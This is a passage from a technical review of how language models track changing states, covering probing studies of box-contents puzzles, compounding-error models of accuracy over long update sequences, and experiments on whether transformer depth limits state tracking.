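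With 20 groups of items, position determined the answer almost alone at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle it accounted for only about 20 percent of answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups. The researchers modelled the score of group i as

w₁ · N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ · [i = l] + w₃ · [i = r]

where N is a bell curve centred on the position p, and each bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The lexical signal picks out group l and the reflexive signal group r. The curve is widest for positions in the middle, and w₂ and w₃ depend on where in the list l and r are. On a scale where 1 means identical predictions, this formula matched Gemma 2 2B's probabilities with an average score of 0.95. Position alone scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely.

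The direct pointer is useful because a token can't attend to later tokens. In "the computer is in Box Q", "computer" comes before "Q", so the hidden state at "computer" cannot contain the box. The model therefore can't find the object by searching for one labelled "Q", and needs some other reference to it.

### Searching for a running record

None of these studies included updates to boxes. Tang and colleagues added them, with sentences that put an object into a box, remove one or move one. Their main results are for CodeLlama-13B, with further tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B. They set out two pairs of competing hypotheses:

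| | Hypothesis | What probes at the last word should find |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The model updates a record of all the boxes as it reads | the place of every object |
| H2 | The model gathers facts about one box once the question names it | the contents of that box only |
| H3 | For that box, the model applies the updates one after another, layer by layer | older states in earlier layers, the final state in later ones |
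| H4 | The model handles all the updates to that box at once | no such order |

The probes read the hidden state at "the" in "Box 1 contains the". The probes for the location of every object stayed below 30 percent accuracy on objects that the text mentions. Chance accuracy was about 12 percent, because there are eight possible answers (seven boxes and "nowhere"). The probes for the contents of the box in question reached nearly 90 percent, against a nominal chance accuracy of 50 percent. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same contrast, which favours H2 over H1.

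The gap between the two is smaller than it looks. If a text mentions nine objects and one of them is in the box, a probe that always answers "no" is right 89 percent of the time. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also report that, in CodeLlama, the probes found 63 percent of the objects that were in the box, and 57 percent of the objects they placed there were really there. That is far better than guessing, since a box contains at most three of a hundred possible objects, but it is well short of perfect.

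The researchers also tested whether probes could read a box's contents earlier, at the box number in each update. After "Put the watch into Box 1", for example, the model might store the box's current contents at "1". In CodeLlama, probes at these positions found only 29 percent of the objects, and only 13 percent of the objects they predicted were correct. In Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 51 and 15 percent. But this test used only the last layer, where a model is about to predict the next word, so it would have missed a record that exists only in the middle layers.

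To decide between H3 and H4, Tang and colleagues looked for older states of the box in the models' layers. If Box 1 holds a peach, then a peach and a watch, and finally a peach, a watch and an apple, H3 implies that the peach alone should become readable first, the pair a few layers later and all three last. They found no such order in CodeLlama or Llama-3.1-70B, even though they counted only cases that the model answered correctly. Older states were readable at about the same layers as the final one, but less accurately. This is expected under H4, because successive states share many objects.

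### What the failed probes cannot prove

A linear probe's failure does not show that the information is missing. Linear probes for black and white discs failed on Othello-GPT because the model represented the discs as "mine" and "theirs". A language model could likewise represent an object as being in the same box as another object, or in the box mentioned second, and a linear probe for fixed box numbers could not detect this.

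The record could also be spread over the text. If the hidden state at each box's latest mention held that box's contents, the model could retrieve the contents it needed without copying those of all seven boxes to the last word. The probes at the last word therefore rule out only a complete, linearly readable copy there. The probes at the box numbers test for a spread-out record, but less thoroughly.

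H4 has a similar weakness, because a model could go through intermediate steps that don't match any earlier state of the box, or handle several updates within one layer. The experiments that change hidden states are stronger evidence of how the model works.

### Why older models seemed to keep a record

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021), an influential earlier study, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on two older models, BART and T5, using two datasets. In one, people drain, pour and mix beakers of coloured liquid. In the other, TextWorld, a player moves through rooms and handles objects in a text adventure.

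The beaker results are weaker than the TextWorld results because, as Kim and Schuster later showed, the probes nearly always failed on beakers that changed without ending up empty. In TextWorld, the probes correctly read every property of an object, or every relation between two objects, in 95 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 82 percent for the best simple baseline. They correctly read the complete state in 54 percent of cases for T5 and 49 percent for BART, while a baseline that assumed no change was correct in 10 percent.

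Li, Nye and Andreas also showed that the models use some of this information. They took two texts with the same opening description, the first of which drains the first beaker and the second of which drains the second. They then copied the encoded description of the second beaker from the second text into the first, which should make both beakers look empty. The share of T5's next instructions that made sense with both beakers empty rose from 38 to 75 percent, and BART's rose from 20 to 58 percent. But this experiment only involved emptying beakers, and the last instruction alone shows that a beaker has been emptied.

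The two studies differ in almost every respect that matters here:

| | Li, Nye and Andreas | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | BART and T5, mostly fine-tuned on the same kind of text | CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, as released |
| Can a token draw on later text? | yes | no |
| Tokens probed | the beaker's opening description, or mentions of the object | the last word of the question |
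| Model's task | predict the next instruction, or the next action and the game's response | complete a sentence about one box |

The second row probably matters most. BART and T5 first encode the whole text in both directions, so the hidden states over "the second beaker has 2 green" can reflect a later instruction to drain it. Li, Nye and Andreas found the final contents in the hidden states over such opening descriptions. Llama models cannot store them there, because their hidden states over a description don't change after the model has read it.

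The models' tasks also differed in how much of the state was useful. Knowing which beakers are empty helps a model predict the next instruction, whatever it is, whereas a question about Box 1 makes the other six boxes irrelevant. Fine-tuning mattered less, since probes for the beakers' states in T5 were right 74.1 percent of the time without it and 75.5 percent with it. The two studies are therefore compatible. A model that reads in both directions can attach some information about the final state to each object, while one that reads only forwards collects it later.

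### Putting an object into a box

CodeLlama retrieves an object added later much as it retrieves one described at the start. Suppose the peach is in Box 1 at the start and the text later says "Put the watch into Box 1". Using path patching, Tang and colleagues found the same four kinds of attention heads for both objects as in Llama 7B. Heads at the "1" in each sentence link that sentence's object to the box. Heads at the "1" in the question attend to these earlier mentions, and heads at the last word collect the positions and then the objects.

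The two circuits share many heads in the last two steps but few in the first two. The researchers could still swap the groups of heads that link an object to its box and keep most of the accuracy, so these groups do similar work in both circuits. The circuits also pass on positions in the same way. A set of directions in the hidden states that the researchers identified for the opening description worked just as well for added objects, and vice versa.

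So when the watch goes in, the model makes a second link to Box 1 and doesn't need to change its record of the box. The question then causes the model to retrieve both links. CodeLlama's mistakes are consistent with this. After one such update, the first object it named was right 91 percent of the time, but its full answer was right only about 19 percent of the time. It often listed either the original objects or the added ones, but seldom both.

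### The remove tag

Removal is harder to explain because the model has to leave out a word that appears twice in the text. Tang and colleagues first compared CodeLlama's scores for each object with and without a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". The sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, probably because it made clear that the answer should be an object. The removed object gained less than the others, so it fell in the ranking.

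It also fell, though by less, when the jar was removed from a different box than the one in the question. The model was treating the jar as gone from everywhere. This causes no errors in the boxes puzzle, because each object exists only once, so an object removed from one box and not put in another is in none of them. Most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models tested showed the same effect. Two of them, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, had no special training on code, so code training is probably not the cause.

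To find the signal behind this, the researchers trained probes to tell whether an object had never been in a given box, was in it, or had been removed from it. In the removal sentence, the probes could distinguish these cases at both the object and the box number, mostly around layers 5 to 10. For sentences later in the text, accuracy declined steadily at the box number but held up much better at the object, except in sentences that move an object, where the preceding text doesn't determine which box comes next.

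To see which signal the model uses, Tang and colleagues erased the directions that the probes read, one layer at a time. Erasing them at the word "jar" in an early layer brought the jar back into the answer, but erasing them at the box number did not, although the probes were more accurate there. Several stronger interventions at the box number also failed. The model therefore stores which box the jar left but doesn't appear to use that fact. The signal it uses, which they call a remove tag, is tied only to the object.

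For added objects, the box number does matter. Erasing the "exists" signal at the box number made the model leave out the added object but keep the others. Erasing it at the object worked less well. A move combines both signals. "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1" puts a remove tag on the apple and links the apple to Box 1. Presumably that link can outweigh the tag, since otherwise the apple would be missing from its new box too.

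This explanation is incomplete. When the researchers tested how the tag reaches the last word, patching the entire removal sentence had the predicted effect in only about 15 percent of cases. Most of these experiments also gave the model no worked examples. Without them, Llama-3.1-70B listed the exact contents of a box only 29 percent of the time after one update to that box, compared with 91 percent with two worked examples. Some of the patterns in CodeLlama weakened or disappeared with worked examples, so the model may partly change its method when the prompt makes the task clearer.

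### Three predicted failures

If removal ignores the box, it should cause errors whenever the box matters. The original puzzle contains no such cases, so Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations:

- Removing an object from a box it isn't in. The hat is in Box 3, and the text says "Remove the hat from Box 0." Box 3 should still contain the hat.
- Two objects with the same name. There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, and the text removes the one in Box 0. Box 3 should still contain a pill.
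- Putting an object back. The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it into Box 0. Box 0 should contain the peach.

The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out. The repair columns show how often erasing the remove tag brought it back in those cases.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B: left out | Repaired | Llama-3.1-70B: left out | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed from the wrong box | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
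| Two objects with the same name | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Removed, then put back | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

These predictions are some of the best evidence for the remove tag, because they came from the internal analysis and concern errors the usual test cannot reveal. The case of the two pills is the clearest. The first case is more ambiguous, because a person told to remove the hat from Box 0 might assume the writer had confused the boxes and meant the hat in Box 3.

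The repairs confirm that the tag causes many of the errors, although the rates are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer worked best. For CodeLlama, erasing the tag would reduce the failures in the first situation from 84 to about 29 percent of all texts. It helps much less when the peach goes back into a box. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model must then also identify which update came last, and erasing the tag doesn't provide that information.

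Llama-3.1-70B failed on only 1 percent of texts in this third situation, or about three texts, so its 50 percent repair rate means very little. A tag that always suppressed the peach would have caused far more errors, so the larger model must have some way to let a later "put" override an earlier "remove", even though it still often confuses the two pills.

### Why this is not an associative scan

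Fine-tuned models that learn the associative algorithm also work in parallel, but they merge neighbouring updates before the result reaches the last token. For example, the input might be "Put the watch into Box 1. Remove the peach from Box 1." After a merge, the hidden state at the end of the second sentence would hold the combined effect of both sentences, which is to add the watch and remove the peach.

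In the pretrained models, each sentence seems to keep its own links and tags until the question arrives. Tang and colleagues looked for remove tags that carry over from one sentence to the next, and their probes did hardly better than chance, which was 33 percent. The last word then collects the separate pieces. This takes roughly the same number of layers for two updates as for ten, but the model has to combine the pieces by a simple rule:

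contents = objects linked to the box − objects with a remove tag

The rule doesn't use the order of the updates, but it works as long as no object returns after being removed and no two objects share a name. An associative scan would handle the returning peach correctly, because merging blocks preserves the order of the updates. Gathering would fail on a list of swaps, because no single swap determines where an object ends up.

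Tang and colleagues suspect that pretrained models have little need to merge updates in these texts because the updates name the objects. "Put the watch into Box 1" contains part of the answer, so a model only has to find it, whereas a model must combine "Swap positions 2 and 3" with what came before. This would explain why studies of permutations and studies of boxes find different mechanisms.

The suggestion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the permutation models were also smaller and had learned from a correct state after every update. The updates in Tang and colleagues' experiments always named the objects. A direct test would use instructions that don't, such as "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2", which Kim and Schuster included in a harder version of the puzzle. A pretrained model couldn't then find what is in Box 2 by collecting the objects named alongside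 it, so it would have to trace the contents back through other boxes or combine the updates in some way.

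## How does accuracy fall as the sequence grows?

How accuracy falls depends on how the model answers. Pretrained models that must answer directly fail once they have to combine two permutations. Models that write out their steps can stay accurate for hundreds of updates, and the best can for a thousand. On long texts about changing objects, accuracy mostly declines steadily, even for models that can still find single facts almost perfectly.

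### The simplest prediction

Suppose a model applies each update correctly with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never recovers from one. The probability that it applies n updates without error is then pⁿ.

| Accuracy per update | 10 updates | 100 updates | 1,000 updates | Length at which half succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | about 0 | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
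| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

The last column comes from solving pⁿ = 0.5, which gives n = ln 0.5 / ln p, or roughly 0.69 / (1 − p) when p is close to 1. A model that makes a tenth as many errors can therefore go about ten times as many steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in single-step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. It also reports that the accuracy of real models changes during a task, and that they may correct their mistakes.

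A model that writes out its work reads its own earlier output, so one mistake can make others more likely. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) has a model carry out the MD5 hash function through a chain of 196 dependent steps, and presents the result as evidence against pessimism about compounding errors. With 99 percent accuracy per step, such a chain would succeed only 14 percent of the time. To raise the accuracy of each step, the system repeats single operations and compares the answers.

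### Failure at the second update

The accuracy of direct answers can fall much faster than pⁿ predicts. Lee tested Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base, a small pretrained model, on S5. It answered 296 of 299 one-update problems correctly, or 99 percent, so pⁿ predicts 98 percent for two updates, or about 293 of 299. The model got only 2 right, which is no better than the 2 or 3 expected from guessing at random among the 120 possible orders.

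The model scored at chance on two updates, the shortest sequence that requires it to combine updates. Its high score on one update is misleading, since a model can earn it by copying the update. Two updates are too few for small errors to add up, and they take up too little text for length to explain the result.

Lee doesn't report what the small model wrote, but if it copied the latest update, as the larger Qwen3.8-27B typically did, that would explain its scores. With two updates, copying the second gives the right answer only if the first left everything in place, which happens one time in 120 if all permutations are equally likely.

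The small model's hidden states contain the information needed to track the state. Lee trained a small classifier, called a selector, to read each update from one of the model's middle layers, and an ordinary program combined the results. This system read every update correctly in all 299 test sequences, each with about 43,700 updates. The selector had learned from labelled updates, so the comparison with the unaided model isn't equal. But the result shows that the model can represent the individual updates over a very long text and still fail to combine two of them in its answer.

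With the selector, errors compound as the formula assumes. In a rerun on another machine, the selector misread one update, the 278th in its sequence, and the program's state was wrong at all 43,410 positions from there to the end.

### How far written steps go

When Qwen3.8-27B could write out its reasoning, it solved most problems at every length up to 128 updates. The table compares its results with two versions of the formula. The scores for two and four updates count the model's correct answers, while those for longer sequences count the cases in which every state along the way was right.

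| Updates | Correct | Predicted with p = 98% | Predicted with p = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 of 100 | 96% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 99 of 100 | 92% | 99.6% |
| 8 | 100 of 100 | 85% | 99% |
| 16 | 50 of 50 | 72% | 98% |
| 32 | 50 of 50 | 52% | 97% |
| 64 | 23 of 25 | 27% | 94% |
| 128 | 6 of 8 | 8% | 88% |
| 256 | 1 of 4 | 0.6% | 77% |

The value of p that fits the accuracy at two updates is far too low to fit the accuracy at 32, so a constant risk of error at each step can't explain the four errors on the shortest problems. Perhaps the model sometimes answered short problems without working through them carefully, but the scores can't show whether it did.

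A p of 99.9 percent fits better up to 128 updates but predicts too few failures beyond that. At that value, three or more of four attempts at 256 updates would fail only about 4 percent of the time. The model probably becomes less reliable as its written solution grows, although four sequences are very weak evidence. It wrote 230 to 250 tokens per update on problems of 8 to 32 updates. At that rate, a solution for 256 updates would take about 60,000 tokens. None of the runs reached the output limit.

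At 64 updates, the model got the final state right in 24 sequences and every state right in 23. So in at least one sequence it wrote down a wrong state and still finished correctly, which the simple formula doesn't allow for.

### A thousand swaps

Lee also tested newer and larger models on a plainer version of the task. Each document, in Korean, names five people and their rooms, then lists 100, 300 or 1,000 pairs who swap rooms. An answer counts as correct only if all five rooms are right. The models could reason at length but had instructions not to run code. These are the results for five documents with 1,000 swaps each:

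| Model | Documents solved | Reasoning tokens per document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 | 27,661 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 24,906 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 15,534 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 4 | 11,289 |
| Gemini 4 | 4 | not reported |
| Grok 4.7 | 1 | not reported |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | not reported |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B | 0 | reached the limit of 32,768 |
| Answering "nobody moved" | 1 | none |

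The last row is the baseline of giving everyone's starting room. It solves the one document in which everybody ends up where they started, so a score of one in five is no evidence of tracking. The baseline also places 1.4 people correctly on average, compared with 1.2 for Terra, 0.8 for Luna and 0.6 for Qwen. But most of its 1.4 comes from that one document, and a random arrangement would place one person correctly on average, so these three models were simply near chance. (Lee writes that Qwen returned the starting rooms. It can't have done so on every document, or it would have matched the baseline.)

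Sonnet's reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the number of swaps, from a median of 3,092 tokens at 100 swaps to 9,037 at 300 and 27,661 at 1,000, or about 30 tokens per swap. Sol used 24 tokens per swap at 100 swaps but 16 at 1,000, and still solved every document. Both used far fewer tokens per update than the 27-billion-parameter model, although that model's updates could move all five objects at once.

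Some failures were abrupt. Terra solved all ten documents with 100 or 300 swaps and none with 1,000. Even the most favourable value of p would produce that pattern only about 1.5 percent of the time. Nemotron solved nine of the ten shorter documents but none of the long ones, because it ran out of tokens before answering each time. We can't tell whether its working was correct up to that point.

To test whether the models were misreading the updates, Lee asked seven of them only to list the pair named in each line, in chunks of 50 lines, and had a program apply the swaps. All seven, including Terra, Luna, Qwen and Nemotron, then solved every document, so they could evidently read the updates. But chunking also shortens the text, so the comparison changes both the task and the length of the input. In related experiments on long puzzles, *LEAD* (2026) compared shortening the context with giving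 models one isolated step at a time, and found that isolating the steps accounted for most of the improvement in reliability.

A single misread pair can make an answer wrong. Of two models with 4 billion parameters, one misread one pair in 4,950 and the other misread two in 5,000, and every wrong answer they gave came from just one misread pair.

All of these results need independent confirmation. They come from a preprint by one author at a company, Attractor Dynamics, which withholds the trained selectors and the methods for training them. The tests also used only five documents per length, so a model that solves all five could have a true success rate as low as 55 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The models ran with different reasoning settings, and Gemini and Grok ran through a coding program.

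### When the output limit causes the drop

Lee's preprint also includes a test on StateBench, another group's benchmark, where frontier models had failed on long inputs at the soluble and general levels. Lee gave three of those models 30 problems per condition, with a limit of 16,384 output tokens, and separately counted the replies that finished within the limit. Lee also ran the two GPT models with four times the limit and high reasoning effort.

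| Model | Level and input length | Solved | Solved among finished replies | Solved with higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | soluble, 32,000 tokens | 17 of 30 | 17 of 17 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | general, 32,000 tokens | 4 of 30 | 3 of 6 | not tested |
| GPT-6 Sol | soluble, 32,000 tokens | 1 of 30 | 1 of 28 | 4 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol | general, 32,000 tokens | 0 of 30 | 0 of 26 | 1 of 30 |
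| GPT-6 Luna | soluble, 16,000 tokens | 1 of 30 | 1 of 28 | 2 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | general, 16,000 tokens | 2 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

On the soluble level, Opus was right every time it finished, so it scored 57 percent only because it hit the output limit on the other problems. Sol and Luna nearly always finished but were still wrong, and a higher output limit hardly helped. A graph of accuracy against sequence length would show a drop for both companies' models, but Opus's would come from unfinished answers and Sol and Luna's mostly from wrong ones. The original StateBench curves may also combine these two causes.

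The models solved 29 or 30 problems in every condition when they only extracted the updates and a program combined them. When they could write and run code, they solved 24 to 30.

### Long texts

The studies so far count updates. Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, instead set the length of the input in tokens, from 8,000 to 512,000, and compared 30 models. Their benchmark has six state-tracking tasks:

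- finding balls under cups after many swaps
- counting coins in piles that grow, shrink and trade places
- working out which orders remain in a simulated stock market, and what a new one would buy
- choosing the next useful command in a machine-learning project with several goals
- writing a few lines of a program as they stand after many edits
- finding two neighbouring code changes whose order has been switched

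For comparison, Yen and colleagues gave the models recall tests, in which the answer appears somewhere in the text. To combine the six state-tracking scores, they express each as the number of standard deviations above or below its task's average across all models and lengths up to 128,000 tokens, so zero is average performance. The table shows some open base models, which have not been further trained to follow instructions.

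| Model | Recall, 8K tokens | Recall, 128K tokens | State tracking, 8K | State tracking, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.8% | 98.8% | 0.65 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 95.9% | 98.1% | 0.46 | −0.20 |
| Kimi Linear | 98.6% | 97.7% | 0.20 | −0.41 |
| ProLong 8B | 96.8% | 95.1% | 0.15 | −0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 49.1% | 0.45 | −0.46 |
| Simple guessing strategies | | | −0.16 | −0.40 |

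The first four models can still find a fact in 128,000 tokens, but their state tracking has fallen to near the level of simple guessing, so forgetting the text in general can't explain their decline. Such forgetting may well explain much of Llama's decline, since its recall also fell by half. The stronger commercial models declined too. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all scored around 2 at 8,000 tokens and between 0.5 and 1.3 at 128,000.

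The last row shows that guessing also gets harder as the sequence grows. For example, repeating the starting number of coins is right less often after more changes. This may explain some of the decline in the models' scores.

Longer inputs also contain more updates and, in some tasks, a larger state. The cup task has 100 tables with five cups each, and the question is about the three balls on one table, so only about one swap in a hundred is relevant. If each swap takes 15 to 20 tokens to describe, that table has about five swaps in 8,000 tokens and 60 to 85 in 128,000. In the machine-learning task, the number of goals also grows with the input. The benchmark therefore shows that long, changing situations are hard for models, but not how much of the difficulty comes from the length of the text, the number of updates or the number of objects.

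Yen and colleagues also ran two comparisons that kept the length fixed and changed something else. When they raised the share of swaps in the coin task from 10 to 90 percent, four models lost up to half their performance on shorter inputs. At 128,000 tokens, the models scored about 60 percent on both versions, which is less than they would have scored by repeating the starting numbers. When the market task's events were listed from newest to oldest, accuracy mostly changed by less than three points. A model that updated its record after each event should do much worse on the reversed list. The small difference fits better with the parallel gathering that Tang and colleagues found in the boxes puzzle, though scores alone can't identify the method.

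Reasoning can make the decline steeper. At 8,000 tokens, the version of Qwen3.5 35B that reasons before answering scored 0.97, twice the base model's score. At 16,000 tokens it scored −0.23, below the base model's 0.29. Reasoning models had about 16,000 extra tokens to work in, and many used them all going through the updates one by one. One Qwen model ran out at swap 817. Raising the limit to 32,000 didn't help overall, so the limit is only part of the explanation. Sonnet 5.5 needed 27,661 tokens for Lee's 1,000 swaps, so 16,000 would be too few for a model that works the same way.

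### More steps or a more complicated state?

Accuracy might also fall because the situation becomes harder to describe: after ten changes, more things differ from how they started. An experiment on the 2023 version of ChatGPT separates this factor from the number of steps. Yang and Ettinger first published the experiment in *Can You Follow Me?* (2023), and Yang reprints it with its full results in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026).

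The puzzle has ten boxes, each with a key inside. At each step, someone opens a box and takes the key. The model must then output whether each box is open and whether each key has been taken. Each step permanently changes exactly two of these 20 true-or-false values. The prompt shows the correct values for the first two to five steps. In some versions, random strings replace words such as "opened", so the model can't rely on their usual meaning.

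With two worked steps and ordinary words, ChatGPT got 92 percent of the values right but got all 20 right only 22 percent of the time. That is close to the 19 percent given by the pⁿ formula (0.92²⁰) when n is the number of values to report instead of the number of updates. With five worked steps, the model got 95 percent of values and 36 percent of complete states right, and 0.95²⁰ is also 36 percent. A larger state can therefore lower exact accuracy even if the model tracks each part just as well.

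When Yang asked for the state after every step, accuracy fell as the steps accumulated. With two worked steps, the share of fully correct states dropped from 60 to 40 percent by the third step. To find out why, Yang skipped some early steps and started the puzzle in the state they would have produced, so that fewer steps led to an equally complicated final state.

| Worked steps and wording | All steps | Early steps skipped |
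|---|---|---|
| 2, ordinary words | 22% | 46% |
| 2, random strings | 19% | 48% |
| 5, ordinary words | 36% | 60% |
| 5, random strings | 52% | 54% |

In three of the four versions, skipping steps raised the share of fully correct states by 24 to 29 points. The complexity of the state can't explain that difference, so the steps must have lowered accuracy. Skipping steps also shortens the prompt, so the test can't show whether the number of updates or the length of the text matters more. Each score also comes from only 50 samples, and the model is long obsolete.

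The errors show another way the simple formula fails. Many were in values that the latest step hadn't affected. ChatGPT carried earlier mistakes forward, and it also changed correct values for no reason. Sometimes it changed a wrong value back to the right one, also for no reason. When there are only two possible values, any change to a wrong value corrects it, whereas a wrong order of five objects can change to 119 other orders, only one of which is right.

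### Comparing the declines

The studies vary different things, so their curves can't simply be laid over one another.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What changed with it | Shape of the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, direct answers | 1 or 2 updates | almost nothing | chance from the second update |
| Lee, written steps | 2 to 256 updates | length of the model's own working | nearly flat to 64, then falling |
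| Lee, room swaps | 100 to 1,000 updates | length of text and working | none for some models, abrupt for others |
| Yen and colleagues | 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | updates, and sometimes the size of the state | steady for most models, abrupt for some that reason |
| Yang | number of steps | length of the prompt | steady |

Immediate failure means that the model cannot combine updates under those conditions, so p cannot be estimated from its score on one update. A sharp cutoff suggests a method that works up to some limit, which may be the number of tokens the model can write or the lengths it saw in training, as with the fine-tuned permutation models.

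A steady decline looks most like compounding errors, and sometimes the formula fits it quite well. In the boxes puzzle, Code Llama 70B was right 77 percent of the time after one update to a box. The formula then predicts 59, 46 and 35 percent after two, three and four updates, and the actual figures were 54, 47 and 41 percent. In the running-totals test of Hou and colleagues, accuracy fell more slowly than the formula predicts. It went from 52 percent after one change to 18 percent after four or more, compared with a prediction of at most 8 percent.

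Averaging across models can make accuracy appear to fall more slowly than errors would compound. Suppose half the models in a study are right 99 percent of the time at each update and the other half only 50 percent. Their average after one update is 74.5 percent, and compounding that figure over ten updates gives 5 percent. The actual average after ten would be 45 percent, because the better models would still be right about 90 percent of the time. The same happens when some test items are much easier than others. Averaging can also hide sharp cutoffs, since the average declines gradually if every model fails abruptly but at a different length.

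## Does limited depth explain the failures?

Limited depth explains some of the failures, but probably not why pretrained models fail after two updates. Small transformers trained on the hardest permutations lose track at a length that grows with their number of layers. But transformers also fail on problems that a few layers can solve, so limited depth cannot be the only cause.

A transformer that answers directly can perform only as many sequential steps as it has layers. If this limit causes the failures, models with more layers should stay accurate on longer sequences. Extra sequential computation should also help, even without extra parameters. And models should have little trouble with problems such as parity, which a fixed number of layers can solve at any length.

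### More layers, longer sequences

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained transformers with two, four and eight layers from random weights. Their main task used A5, the group of 60 even rearrangements of five objects, where no simple count narrows down the state. The models answered directly and were trained to give the correct state after every update. The researchers measured the tracked prefix, the longest stretch from the start of the sequence over which accuracy is at least 90 percent at every position.

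The table compares the results with two simple methods, one that applies a single update per layer and one that doubles the length of the merged blocks with each layer.

| Layers | One update per layer | Doubling per layer | Measured tracked prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | about 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | about 30 |
| 8 | 8 | 256 | about 110 |

The prefix grows with depth, as predicted. In the two-layer and four-layer models, its length also stayed about the same when the inputs got longer. Both models' prefixes are longer than doubling at each layer would allow, so some of their layers must combine more than two blocks at once.

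The eight-layer model falls well short of doubling, but its limit may come partly from the training budget. At inputs of 256 updates, that budget was too small even for problems that only require counting, so the comparison stopped at 128.

*Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (Heo, Ngotiaoco and colleagues, 2026) also tested transformers with one to eight layers on A5. The longest sequence the models handled with more than 90 percent accuracy grew with depth, roughly following a theoretical curve on which T updates take about log₂ T + 1 layers. The graph makes the trend look cleaner than it was, because it leaves out models with more than four layers that did no better than shallower ones. Zhang and Li's models on S3 also improved with depth.

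Heo and colleagues' theory explains why a model might do well on a task it can't solve exactly. They consider networks in which the order of the updates makes no difference within a layer, so order can matter only through the way the layers are stacked. For a task that no fixed number of such layers can solve exactly, they prove that some network with k layers has an error over a short stretch on the order of

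ε^(2ᵏ)

where ε is less than 1 and measures how much the updates can change the state in that stretch. If ε is 0.5, this expression falls from 0.25 with one layer to 0.06 with two and 0.004 with three.

The proof applies to state-space models, a kind of recurrent network, and assumes exact arithmetic. For transformers it is only an analogy, though experiments on transformers are consistent with it. The related proof behind the log₂ T + 1 curve allows the state's size to grow exponentially with sequence length, so it doesn't show that a network of practical size could do the same.

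The TC0 result concerns exact solutions for every sequence, and He and colleagues extend the theory to whether a fixed-depth transformer could be right most of the time. Building on a 2013 result by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola, they show that it couldn't for A5. If a shallow circuit did noticeably better than guessing on long random sequences, it could be turned into a circuit that solves all of them, which most theorists believe is impossible. On S5, the best a shallow circuit could do is use parity to narrow its guess. The theorem doesn't say at what length a model with a given number of layers must fail.

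In all these experiments, the deeper models also had more parameters. Repeating the same layers adds sequential steps without adding many parameters.

### Running the same layers again

In *PAR*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) modified Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with 24 layers, so that layers 9 to 16 run as many times as needed before the last eight produce the answer. They trained the kth pass through these layers to give the state after the first k updates. After each pass, they rescaled the hidden states to their size after the first pass, because small changes in size would otherwise build up. This amounts to the sequential algorithm, with eight layers for each update.

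In the main test, items change places among five boxes. The researchers trained the model on at most 32 moves and tested it on up to 512, 16 times the longest training length. The model makes one pass per move, so at 512 moves the input goes through 4,112 layers in a row. Averaged over six training runs, the model got all five boxes right 99.5 percent of the time after 256 moves and 95.5 percent after 512.

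The controls come from a version with training examples of at most 16 moves and a question about a single box, so guessing is right 20 percent of the time. The extrapolation factor is the number of moves at which accuracy falls below 60 percent, divided by 16. The 60 percent threshold is halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy. The longest test had 256 moves, so the highest measurable factor is 16.

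| Model | 32 moves | 64 moves | Extrapolation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 24 layers, one pass | 19% | 20% | 1.62 |
| 48 layers, all with their own weights | 39% | 14% | 1.76 |
| Repeated layers, random number of passes in training | 55% | 20% | 1.95 |
| PAR | 100% | 100% | 16 |

Doubling the number of layers shifted the point of failure only from about 26 moves to 28. This doesn't contradict the results on A5, where the training sequences were as long as the test sequences. More layers can help a model learn longer sequences, but they don't ensure that what it learns from short sequences carries over to longer ones.

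Extra passes alone are also not enough. The factor fell to about 1.8 without the rescaling, and it was about 2 when the final answer was the target for every pass. Sequential computation helped a great deal once the model was trained on what each pass should do.

The starting weights also mattered. On A5, PAR reached a factor of 16 when training began from the pretrained model, but only about 1.4 when it began from a model that had already learned to handle 16 updates in a single pass. Wang and colleagues conclude that the latter model kept its one-pass solution and never learned to use the repeated layers one update at a time.

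Results on larger models were less reliable. For each version of Qwen2.5 tested, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the best of three training runs reached 100 percent accuracy at 256 moves, but the averages ranged from 58 to 81 percent. The same models stayed near chance with a single pass, so their larger size did not make up for the lack of repeated passes.

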